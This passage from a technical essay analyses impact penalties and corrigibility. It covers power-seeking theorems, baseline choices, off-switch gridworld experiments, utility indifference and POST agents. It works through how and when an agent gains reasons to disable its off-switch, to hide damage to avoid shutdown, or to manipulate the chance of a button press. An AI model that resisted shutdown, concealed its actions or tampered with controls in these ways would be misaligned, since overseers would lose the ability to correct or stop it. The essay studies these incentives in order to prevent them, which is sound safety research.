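The philosopher David Thorstad disputes what follows from results of this kind. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five objections, which the newer *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reorganizes into three. His main target is the argument that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

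One objection is that the theorem supports a different premise, since it concerns agents avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense. They define "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to save the whales. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't affect the result about shutdown.

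Thorstad's second objection does bear on shutdown. He replaces the single off state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers would have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

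A more realistic change to the room has a similar effect. Suppose the off state records how the robot left the door, the vase and the shutter. There are now eight off states and eight in which the robot is running. Half of the reshuffled reward functions now have their highest reward at an off state, up from one in nine, although only the designer's notation has changed. Switching off immediately is still optimal for fewer reward functions than staying on, since it leads to only one of the sixteen states, but the robot is now as likely to end up off as on.

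The third objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else will shut itself down, however many rearrangements favour staying on. The count predicts behaviour only if there was a real chance of the agent acquiring one of those other sets of values. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old woman across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options doesn't make a crime much more likely.

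Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They say some reshuffled versions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem is best read as describing what to expect when nobody knows anything about the reward function, so it is weak evidence about an agent whose designers trained it to accept shutdown.

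Thorstad's objections to counting have much less force against an agent-centric penalty, because the designer has made the count part of the reward. An agent that maximizes its reward will act on the count, even if it reflects only how the designer represented the off state.

Thorstad (2024) also objects that reinforcement learning is too simple a model for an agent clever enough to threaten humanity. Turner and Tadepalli had addressed a related limitation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They acknowledge that trained agents may not come close to maximizing reward, and they extend the result to other ways of making decisions, including random ones. In all of these, changing a parameter can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. They also speculate that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, which Thorstad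 says goes well beyond what they proved.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial reply that does not depend on counting states. He compares the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to an agent. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, because it can no longer influence anything. If it had survived, it could have obtained roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have had others to choose from. Tarsney proves that when one set contains the other, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Splitting the off state into many copies makes no difference here, as long as the switched-off agent can't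 choose among them.

The reply has limits, which Tarsney mostly acknowledges. Real choices usually close some possibilities and open others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's, and the result gives no prediction. Tarsney expects the result to be more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The random goals also treat all outcomes alike, so Thorstad's point about training still applies. Tarsney leaves open how hard it will be to train such tendencies out of an agent.

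The argument about survival also relies on the same idealization as relative reachability, that an agent can get the results of being off by doing nothing. In the room, this is nearly true for the door, the vase and the shutter, but less true for the person, who might reach into the robot's machinery if the robot were off but not if it were only standing still.

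## Choosing the baseline and the direction of the penalty

A robot whose penalty counts only what the robot itself can reach can still let people switch it off. Its response to a shutdown attempt also depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty is decrease-only or absolute.

An agent-centric penalty can go wrong in two ways. It may count shutdown as a loss, which gives the robot a reason to stay on even when it has nothing left to do. Or it may count shutdown as harmless but not penalize escaping it, so the robot escapes whenever its task makes that worthwhile. Changing the baseline can correct the first mistake, but the penalty discourages escape only if it applies to gains.

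### The person goes for the switch

Suppose the person in the room is about to press the off switch, which will shut the robot down permanently at the end of the current step. The robot has an unfinished errand worth 10. It can stand still, or it can spend ten steps disabling the switch and finishing the errand. As before, the robot can reach eight configurations while running and only one when frozen. The configurations don't include whether the switch works.

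The table gives the undiscounted penalty for each choice at the moment it takes effect. It also includes a robot that switches itself off when nobody was about to switch it off. The two inaction baselines give the same figures if the robot has been idle until then.

| What the robot does | Against the starting state, either direction | Against inaction, decrease-only | Against inaction, absolute |
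|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the person switch it off | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disables the switch | 0 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Switches itself off unprompted | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

The robot was running in the starting state, so accepting shutdown incurs a penalty of 7/8 and disabling the switch incurs none. An absolute penalty doesn't help, because a robot that disables the switch can reach exactly what it could reach at the start. This robot would disable the switch even if its errand had no value.

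An inaction baseline compares the robot's situation with a world in which the person has pressed the switch. A robot that stands still ends up in that world and incurs no penalty. A robot that disables the switch can reach seven more configurations than it could in the baseline. A decrease-only penalty ignores this gain, so both choices have a penalty of 0 and the robot's choice depends only on the task reward. It will disable the switch whether the reward for the errand is 10 or 0.01. An absolute penalty counts the gain, so disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 7/8.

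Turner first proposed attainable utility in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which describes the pattern in the last column as respect for the expected status quo. The post also proves a modest guarantee. If an agent without the penalty would rather do nothing than disable its switch or shut itself down, adding the penalty doesn't change that preference, because the penalty is always 0 for doing nothing and never negative for the other two actions.

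Without a penalty, our robot would disable the switch, so whether it accepts shutdown depends on the weight β. With stepwise inaction, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 7β/8 only once, because from the next step on the robot would still be running if it skipped its latest action. It therefore accepts shutdown only if 7β/8 exceeds 10, that is, if β is above about 11.4. With the inaction baseline, the robot in the comparison world stays off, so the penalty recurs on all ten steps and a β above about 1.14 is enough.

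The stepwise threshold is the same when the person might not press the switch. If the probability of a press is q, disabling the switch raises the robot's expected reward by 10q and its penalty by 7qβ/8, so q cancels out. A robot that accepts a shutdown that is certain to happen will therefore also accept one that is only possible, provided its model includes the press.

### Shutdown as a case of interference

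To the robot, a person pressing the switch resembles a person eating sushi, because in both cases someone else is about to reduce the robot's options and the robot could prevent it.

The test for interference leaves out the task reward. The starting-state baseline fails this test because disabling the switch scores 7β/8 better than doing nothing. The inaction baseline with a decrease-only penalty passes because both choices score 0. But the robot with the errand still disables the switch, because its reason to resist comes from its task, and the test detects only reasons that come from the penalty. A designer who checks only for interference could miss this.

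So far, the person would have pressed the switch whatever the robot did, but in practice people often switch off a robot because of something it has done. Suppose the robot breaks the vase and the person reaches for the switch in response. Had the robot never acted, the vase would be intact and the robot would still be running, so the inaction baseline has all eight configurations. The robot now incurs a penalty of 7/8 if it lets the person press the switch, but only the 4/8 for the vase if it disables the switch. The survival incentive therefore returns in the situation where people most need the switch to work.

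Stepwise inaction avoids this because the robot skips only its last action, and by then the vase is broken and the person is on the way. Accepting shutdown has a penalty of 0. Under an absolute measure, disabling the switch has a penalty of 3/8 because the robot keeps four configurations instead of one.

But this baseline can also reward concealment. If the designer simulates far enough ahead to include the person's reaction, the penalty for breaking the vase in plain view is 7/8, because it leads to shutdown. The penalty for breaking it unseen is 4/8, so hiding the damage reduces the robot's penalty by 3/8. Turner presents the same mechanism mainly as an advantage, since it gives an agent a reason to avoid anything that would make people shut it down, but acknowledges that the agent may still do small bad things when it is practically sure nobody will find out.

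Stepwise inaction also gives the robot no reason to repair the switch afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) illustrates the general problem with an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, an open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. In a worse example, the agent is driving a car and accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, running the light is the default, and braking would probably incur its own penalty.

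A robot that has disabled its switch is in a similar position. Under stepwise inaction, it has already been penalized, and the new default is that it keeps running. Restoring the switch and having the person press it would count as a loss of 7/8. Under the inaction baseline with an absolute penalty, the robot is penalized 7/8 at every step until it is off, so once it has collected the reward for its errand, it does best to restore the switch and let the person press it.

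In that post, Krakovna suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo the task. This would help with repairs, but the robot that broke the vase would still score better by disabling its switch.

### The Correction gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in a gridworld they call Correction. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The episode ends in shutdown unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it within two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is to leave the task unfinished. Disabling the switch takes 2 points off a performance score that the agent never sees.

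For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They kept γ and λ at their defaults of 0.996 and 0.67. Agents without a model of the world trained for 6,000 episodes, the first 4,000 with random actions. The other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The relative-reachability agent had a weight of 0.2 to match the earlier work on that measure.

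| Agent | Baseline | Direction | Result in Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | Stepwise inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, inaction version | Inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, decrease-only version | Stepwise inaction | Decrease-only | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Decrease-only | Disabled it |
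| Attainable utility, starting-state version | Starting state | Absolute | Disabled it |
| Attainable utility without a world model | Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Absolute | Disabled it |
| No penalty | None | None | Disabled it |

The most informative comparison is between the full version and the decrease-only version, which differ only in the direction of the penalty. Both succeeded in the four gridworlds that tested for damage, offsetting and interference, but of the two, only the full version left the off-switch alone. The inaction version also left the switch alone, but it failed the offsetting test. Of the seven agents, only the full version succeeded in all five gridworlds.

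These worlds are tiny, and the team designed Correction to show this incentive. Still, five of the results match the prediction from the room example that an agent accepts shutdown only when it has both an inaction baseline and an absolute penalty. The agent with no penalty simply follows its task. The agent without a world model is the exception, because it had both features and still disabled the switch.

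### Delayed effects

That agent failed because it looked only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain the problem using the auxiliary function that gives 1 for every step the agent is switched on. The agent will enter a permanent off state unless it disables the switch at step 1 or step 2.

Write Q(disable) and Q(nothing) for the most reward the agent could collect under this function after each action at step 1. The paper gives

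Q(disable) = 1/(1 − γ) = 250

Q(nothing) = γ/(1 − γ) = 249

with γ at 0.996. The penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 is then only 1. A comparison with actually being off would give 250.

The figure of 249 appears to be a slip. By the paper's definitions, the agent is on at step 1 and earns 1 for that step whichever action it chooses. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch at step 2 and stay on for good, for a total of 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 250. The one-step penalty is therefore 0, which makes the problem slightly worse than the paper suggests.

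At step 2 the one-step comparison does work. Doing nothing leads straight to the off state and is worth 1, while disabling the switch is worth 250, so the penalty is 249. But an agent can avoid this penalty by disabling the switch one step early, because the values in the formula assume that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, which for this auxiliary function means disabling the switch then.

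Simulating further ahead solves this, as it does for the vase dropped from a tall building. After nine steps, the agent is still on in one of the planning agents' simulations and off in the other, so the full difference counts.

A rough calculation shows why this changed the result. In the full version, the agent loses about λ by disabling the switch, because the scaled penalty is about 1. It then gains the usual 1 − λ by reaching the goal. Its total is about 1 − 2λ, or −0.34 at the default weight, which is worse than the 0 it gets for accepting shutdown. The agent without a world model loses almost nothing by disabling the switch, so its total is about 1 − λ, or 0.33. This fits the report that this agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

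Looking ahead helps only as far as the simulation goes. If the person would press the switch on the tenth step and the simulation stops at the ninth, the agent can disable the switch without penalty.

### The interruptibility test

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own off-switch test in an earlier version of the same gridworld, called Survival Incentive. They compared eight penalties under two baselines, the starting state and inaction. The penalties were based on unreachability (the difficulty of returning to the baseline), relative reachability or attainable utility, in discounted, undiscounted, decrease-only and absolute versions. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They had no results for stepwise inaction because their method of simulating ahead assumed a deterministic world, and this gridworld wasn't deterministic.

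Under the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch with all three decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, and left it alone with all three absolute versions. This supports Turner and colleagues' expectation that relative reachability would pass with an absolute penalty and a stepwise baseline. Agents with either unreachability penalty also left the switch alone, probably because the baseline here is the switched-off state, which an agent can't return to after permanently disabling its switch.

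The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. All eight of Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state agents left the switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. According to the room table, all nine should have disabled it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents avoided disabling the switch because doing so is irreversible. This is plausible, but shutdown is also irreversible and removes more options. Their explanation works only if the penalty for shutdown soon stops while the penalty for disabling the switch continues.

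We can see this in the room by adding the switch to the description of each state. There are now sixteen states, eight with a working switch and eight with a disabled one, and at the start the robot can reach all of them. Disabling the switch permanently puts half of them out of reach, so the robot pays β/2 at every step from then on. Suppose shutdown ends the episode, which puts all sixteen out of reach but costs the robot β only once. Over the ten steps of the errand, disabling the switch costs 5β. The robot compares 10 − 5β with −β and accepts shutdown if β is above 2.5. (This leaves out any penalty for finishing the errand.)

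If the episode continues and the switched-off robot stays frozen in the room, it incurs a penalty of 15β/16 at each of those ten steps. The total is about 9.4β, which is more than the 5β penalty for disabling the switch, so no value of β makes the robot accept shutdown.

The penalty's weight matters as well. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of their eight weights for each penalty, using a score that counted disabling the switch as unsafe. A pass therefore means that at least one of the weights worked. The decrease-only penalties with an inaction baseline failed at every weight because they gave disabling the switch a penalty of zero, which stays zero even at a weight of 300.

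Turner and colleagues compared their agents at a single weight. Losing the states with a working switch barely lowers the best reward available under a random reward function. In the room, the best of sixteen random rewards averages 16/17 and the best of eight averages 8/9, a fall of under 6%. At a λ of 0.67, the resulting penalty is about 0.04 per step, so disabling the switch is still worthwhile if the goal is a few steps away.

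Turner and colleagues attribute their starting-state agent's failure to delayed effects. The baseline alone seems enough to explain it, because an agent that disables its switch keeps roughly the abilities it started with, however far ahead the simulation looks. They also report that this agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1. If shutdown had carried a large penalty, a higher λ would have given the agent more reason to disable the switch. So the penalty for shutdown probably had little effect in this experiment too, perhaps because the episode ended at shutdown.

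The eight passes give a designer little reassurance, because they seem to depend on the episode ending at shutdown and on a well-chosen weight. A robot that is still scored while it is off has neither protection.

### Does penalizing gains cripple the agent?

The argument for an absolute penalty is that an agent is easier to correct if it gains nothing from escaping shutdown. Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing gains in ability looks odd at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right objective. They answer that people must also remain able to give the agent the right objective. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid correction keeps all its abilities, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

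In 2018, Krakovna and Turner debated the drawbacks of this choice in response to Turner's original post. Krakovna worried that penalizing gains could cripple the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The off-switch in the gridworld might be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should obey, or an obstacle, which it should remove. An absolute penalty applies equally in both cases, and the agent has no way to distinguish them from anything in the gridworld.

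Turner replied that if the agent fails to overcome obstacles, the designer can raise its impact budget, which is the number that version divides the penalty by. Distinguishing signals from obstacles is complicated, and Turner didn't want the method to depend on it. Krakovna asked whether a bigger budget would also weaken the agent's acceptance of shutdown. Turner thought it wouldn't, and argued that an intelligent agent could usually find a low-impact way to do the job.

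Krakovna seems to be right about the budget. Suppose a loose shelf is about to fall on the robot's off switch, and the person would like the robot to move the switch out of the way. Under stepwise inaction, avoiding this shutdown carries a penalty of 7β/8, the same as when the person is about to press the switch. With an errand worth 10, the robot moves the switch away from the shelf only if β is below 11.4, but it obeys the person only if β is above 11.4, so no single weight gives both behaviors.

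A similar problem arises whenever doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna's example was a car that will leave the road unless the agent keeps steering. Steering prevents a crash, and an absolute penalty is as large for preventing an event as for causing it. The more people there are beside the road, the worse the crash would be and the larger the penalty for avoiding it. With enough people there, the agent does better by letting go of the wheel. Turner suggested that the agent could switch on a self-driving car with a single action and so be penalized only once. Krakovna answered that this amounts to using the inaction baseline from the moment of launch, which again penalizes the agent for how people react to the car.

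A decrease-only penalty has a different problem in this example. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but defining one for every task is difficult.

These examples reflected a disagreement about what an impact measure is for. Krakovna wanted it to prevent side effects while leaving the agent free to do a great deal of good, and preferred to look for a separate way of making agents accept shutdown. Turner was content with an agent that wouldn't go far to improve itself, and was thinking of systems that answer technical questions. Turner also thought that without a penalty on gains, the measure would have to be almost exactly right, because a powerful agent would exploit any error in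 it. Krakovna noted that researchers could develop both measures without settling the argument.

Turner's choice looks better for a robot in a room with a working switch, because a missed errand does little harm. But Krakovna's objection is hard to answer when the machine is a car, or anything else that people rely on to prevent harm. Designers have kept using the absolute form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. Several overseers each score an action and a cautious default, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the differences between the two scores.

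*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also supports the distinction between signals and obstacles. It defines good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary between them. It also drops the usual requirement that an agent never bring about its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. An absolute penalty would penalise that agent for doing so. Turner's post listed independence from human values among the strengths of attainable utility, but whether a shutdown is a legitimate instruction depends on what people want.

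A designer can also keep the absolute penalty but not rely on it for shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five terms, from most to least heavily weighted: deference to the human, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it either disables the switch and goes ahead or turns itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower terms can make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with an off-switch, the best policy is always to wait.

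The low-impact term in this scheme is an absolute penalty measured against the agent's current belief about the world. That baseline could be risky on its own. Turner wrote in a comment on Vika's post that comparing with the current state gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown, because the agent is on now and being off would be a large change. Nayebi's agent still waits for the human, because the deference term outweighs any such penalty.

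## Taking the agent's survival out of the measure

Nayebi's scheme leaves the impact penalty unchanged and outweighs it with other terms. A designer can also change the objective so that the robot's survival makes no difference to its score. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives three conditions for an AI that should change its behaviour when someone presses a button. The AI should try to keep the button working, and it should not try to prevent or cause a press.

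Four proposals partly remove the agent's survival from the measure. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which a person is about to permanently switch off a robot with an unfinished errand worth 10. We can also consider a robot that nobody wants to switch off but that might switch itself off. The figures are undiscounted unless they include γ.

### Valuing the state the robot leaves behind

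The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues turns their argument about later tasks in the same environment into a reward. In each state s, the agent earns an auxiliary reward on top of its task reward:

r(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. The researchers considered only tasks of reaching one goal state, so Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that goal from s. They made every state equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if s ends the current task and 1 − γ otherwise.

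Because of D, the agent gains nothing by lasting longer. On a run that ends after T steps, the discounted weights add up to

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T = 1

whatever T is. If the future tasks stay equally achievable, the total auxiliary reward is the same whether the agent stops now or much later. Relative reachability applies its full penalty at every step, so an agent that has already done damage can gain by ending the episode early.

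Suppose the simulated agent begins the next task with all its abilities, even if the current task ended because the person switched the robot off. The auxiliary reward is then β if the vase is intact and β/2 if it is broken. It is β when the robot accepts shutdown, when it finishes the errand and when it switches itself off. This also removes the large penalty for completing a task, so the designer can raise β enough to protect the vase and the robot will still finish its errands.

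The robot still has a reason to resist shutdown, because disabling the switch lets it complete the errand and gain a reward of 10. It incurs no penalty for this unless the designer again includes the switch in the description of each state. If the designer does, permanently disabling the switch halves what the simulated agent can reach and incurs a penalty of β/2, so the robot accepts shutdown if β is above 20.

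All this depends on the simulated agent getting its abilities back. In the formula, the next task starts from the state in which the current one ended. If that state includes the robot being off, the simulated robot is off too. It can then reach only one configuration, so the auxiliary reward falls to β/8 and the robot again loses 7β/8 by accepting shutdown.

The two-state example that Krakovna and colleagues use to show interference also applies to shutdown. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, but the agent can choose to stay in state 0. With no task reward, staying is better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). If state 0 is "on", state 1 is "off" and γ is 0.99, the agent resists shutdown unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to require being off as being on.

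Their solution to interference is a filter. The agent gets credit for a future task only if a reference agent, which has followed a default policy from the start, can complete it too. In the simulation both agents head for the goal, and the one that arrives first waits for the other:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

Here s′ is the reference agent's state, and N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. In a deterministic world this is the smaller of the two reachabilities, and it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

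Like the inaction baseline, the filter can hide the problem with the off state only if the person would have pressed the switch whatever the robot did. If the person presses it in response to a broken vase, accepting shutdown gives β/8 and disabling the switch gives β/2. With abilities restored, both give β/2, so in this case the restored abilities, not the filter, remove the survival incentive.

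The experiments don't test any of this, because none of the five gridworlds has an off switch. They do support the method for avoiding side effects. The exact version with the filter caused no side effects and no interference in four worlds, and ran out of memory in the fifth. Without the filter, the exact version interfered by taking the sushi off the belt. A neural-network approximation ran in all five worlds but was less reliable. With the filter, it interfered with the sushi about 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the filter. In the largest world, where the agent collects coins among three boxes, the approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

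### Comparing with a robot that nobody switched on

Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to the designer, and note that "doing nothing" is hard to define where the agent has no such action. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoid this difficulty by comparing the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. The AI is switched on by a signal that travels down a wire and through an unstable gas. The gas has a tiny chance of blocking the signal, which gives the AI a well-defined alternative to reason about. The penalty is, as usual, a weight μ multiplied by a measure R, which here is how much the expected state of the world depends on whether the signal got through.

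One version of R uses millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If w is a complete list of their values, then

R = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | never on)|

Armstrong and Levinstein leave out variables too closely tied to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption.

This R measures how the world differs, not anyone's options, so the robot's own reach never enters it. Suppose the variables in the room are the door, the vase and the shutter, and the designer exempts the intended result of the errand, much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempt a message the AI sends. R is 0 if the robot accepts shutdown or switches itself off. It is also 0 if the robot disables the switch, so the robot does that and collects its 10. If the switch is one of the variables, disabling it makes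 R equal to 1, and the robot accepts shutdown when μ is above 10. But R is also 1 for opening the door, breaking the vase or doing both, so this version can't distinguish small changes from large ones.

The never-switched-on baseline needs a count that doesn't depend on the robot. It works badly if a designer borrows only the baseline and goes on counting what the robot can reach. In the comparison world the robot is off, and in the frozen model it can reach one configuration. With a decrease-only penalty, the robot incurs 1/8 for breaking the vase, and jamming the shutter as well adds nothing. With an absolute penalty, it incurs 7/8 for running in an undamaged room. If it breaks the vase, the penalty falls to 5/8, because its reach is now closer to that of a switched-off robot. If it switches itself off, the penalty falls to 0. Over the ten steps of the errand, the penalty for staying on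 adds up to 8.75β, so a robot with β above about 1.14 switches itself off and leaves the errand undone.

People's reactions to the AI also complicate the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to turn on, its designers would probably try again, so the comparison world would soon have a running AI in it. They suggest ways to make the AI disregard this. In the actual world, someone who switches off a misbehaving robot may write a report or cancel an order for ten more, neither of which would happen if the robot had never run. The robot then has a reason to avoid any shutdown that would attract attention. Armstrong and Levinstein worry more generally that news of the AI having done anything at all might affect economic policy or the development of AI, in which case no value of μ would give an AI that is both useful and low-impact. Naiff and Goel present their formal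 version of this baseline as a first step, not as something to apply to real problems.

### Compensating the robot for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

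Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version for an agent that takes an action a, sees whether people have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts once more. The agent has one utility function for normal operation, U₁, and another for shutdown, U₂. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome.) A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. If it is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will pay to cause one. Soares and colleagues instead add a correction to U₂:

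f(a) = E[U₁ | no press, a] − E[U₂ | press, a]

The first term adds what the agent could have expected to earn without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to earn by shutting down.

In the room, let U₁ be 10 for the errand and U₂ be 1 for shutting down properly. The correction adds 9, so accepting shutdown is worth 10. Disabling the switch or pressing it itself is also worth 10 to the robot, minus the effort. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

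If the designer adds an impact penalty, the correction has to account for it. Suppose shutdown carries the agent-centric penalty of 7β/8 and the designer calculates the correction from the errand alone. Accepting shutdown is then worth 10 − 7β/8, so the agent again has an incentive to avoid it. If the designer includes the penalty in U₂, the correction rises by 7β/8 and cancels the penalty.

The formula has another weakness, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, so the formula values the plan at 10.

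With an impact penalty, the robot doesn't need to build an arm. Suppose a short cut breaks the vase half the time, and the person reacts to damage in an ordinary, sensible way, switching the robot off whenever it breaks something and never otherwise. The vase is then intact in every run without a press, so the robot ignores the penalty for breaking it and values the short cut at the full 10.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, avoid this by working out the compensation later, from everything that has happened so far:

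C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

Here h is the history up to the change, R is the old reward function and R′ is the new one. V* is the most reward the agent could have expected under R, and V is the reward it now expects under R′ with its own policy π. If h contains a broken vase, V* includes the penalty for it, so the agent now counts that penalty when it considers the short cut. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ afterwards. They also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They tentatively suggest subtracting slightly less than the full second term.

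*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small a bonus can lead an AI to avoid shutdown. The AI in its example has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. It always obeys a shutdown command in one particular state, but nowhere else, and the designer compensates it for the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. Even a faulty AI passes through the state, where people can stop it in time, if going around would bring slightly less reward. But if going around brings slightly more, a faulty AI always avoids the state. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, and no human strategy has a positive expected result. Such a small gain is quite plausible, since the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

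In the room, a robot that expects 10 in compensation will let the person switch it off if evading the switch is worth 9.99, but not if evading is worth 10.01. The designer could raise the compensation to match the best way of evading the switch, but then the robot is indifferent and its choice is undefined. Carey considers having the AI defer to the human when there is a tie. It would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

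Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same sensitivity in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that makes petrol cars worth −2. Without compensation, the agent diverts some production into lobbying to delay the press. With compensation, it doesn't lobby. Holtman then gave the agent actions that press or disable the button. It didn't use them when doing so lowered that step's production by 1%, but it did when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman recommends building the agent and the button so that tampering uses substantial physical resources.

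### Preferring only among runs of the same length

Compensation makes stopping exactly as good as continuing, so a small bonus for either one makes the agent prefer it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a kind of indifference that such bonuses don't change. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) can prefer one run to another only if both last the same number of steps before shutdown. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, even if someone makes the long run much better.

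An agent without a preference between two options chooses between them at random, but this need not apply to whether it allows shutdown. That choice is realistically between gambles. The switch may fail or the person may have second thoughts, so short and long runs both remain possible whatever the agent does. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences will not give anything up to shift probability from one run length to another.

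Suppose that if the robot accepts shutdown, there is a 90% chance that it stops at once and earns 0, and a 10% chance that it runs on and earns 10. Resisting reverses the chances but uses up resources worth 0.5. An ordinary agent resists, because its expected reward is then 8.5 instead of 1. A POST agent compares the short runs, 0 against −0.5, and then the long runs, 10 against 9.5. Accepting is better in both cases. Pressing its own switch would also use up resources, so the robot doesn't do that either. Carey's example of reusing the button's parts is still a problem. If dismantling the switch makes the long run worth 10.5, accepting is no longer better at every length, and the argument doesn't rule out resistance.

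*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, Thornley among them, to train such agents. In their gridworlds an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the run longer. They measure its neutrality as

−Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the run has length l. This is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. Their measure of usefulness is the coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

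Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better because it lets the agent do more good. Suppose the robot can tidy a shelf before its battery runs out, which is worth 1, or recharge first and complete the errand, which is worth 10. An ordinary agent recharges. A fully neutral agent recharges half the time and averages 5.5, yet it counts as perfectly useful because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. The shortfall grows without limit as the longer job becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The objection is strongest when running longer is harmless and people want it, as with recharging, but people who are trying to stop the robot need it to be neutral.

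The definition of POST doesn't mention impact penalties, so the form of a suitable one is a matter of inference. The penalty should only ever compare runs of equal length. For a run that stops at step l, the score could be

total task reward − β · d(s; b)

where s is the state when the robot stops, and b is the state of a comparison world in which the robot did nothing and also stopped at step l. A loss that every run of that length shares, such as the 7/8 for being off, then makes no difference to the robot's choices. An absolute penalty on the robot's own gains would no longer discourage it from disabling the switch, because both robots in any comparison stop at the same step.

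An agent-centric count would be harmless here, but nearly useless. A frozen robot can reach only the present configuration, so its penalty is 1/8 whether it leaves the door open or the vase broken. If the penalty instead counts what any actor with the robot's abilities could reach, it is 0 for an open door and 4/8 for a broken vase. A POST agent therefore still needs a measure of what others can do after it stops.

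### Upkeep, haste and unfinished duties

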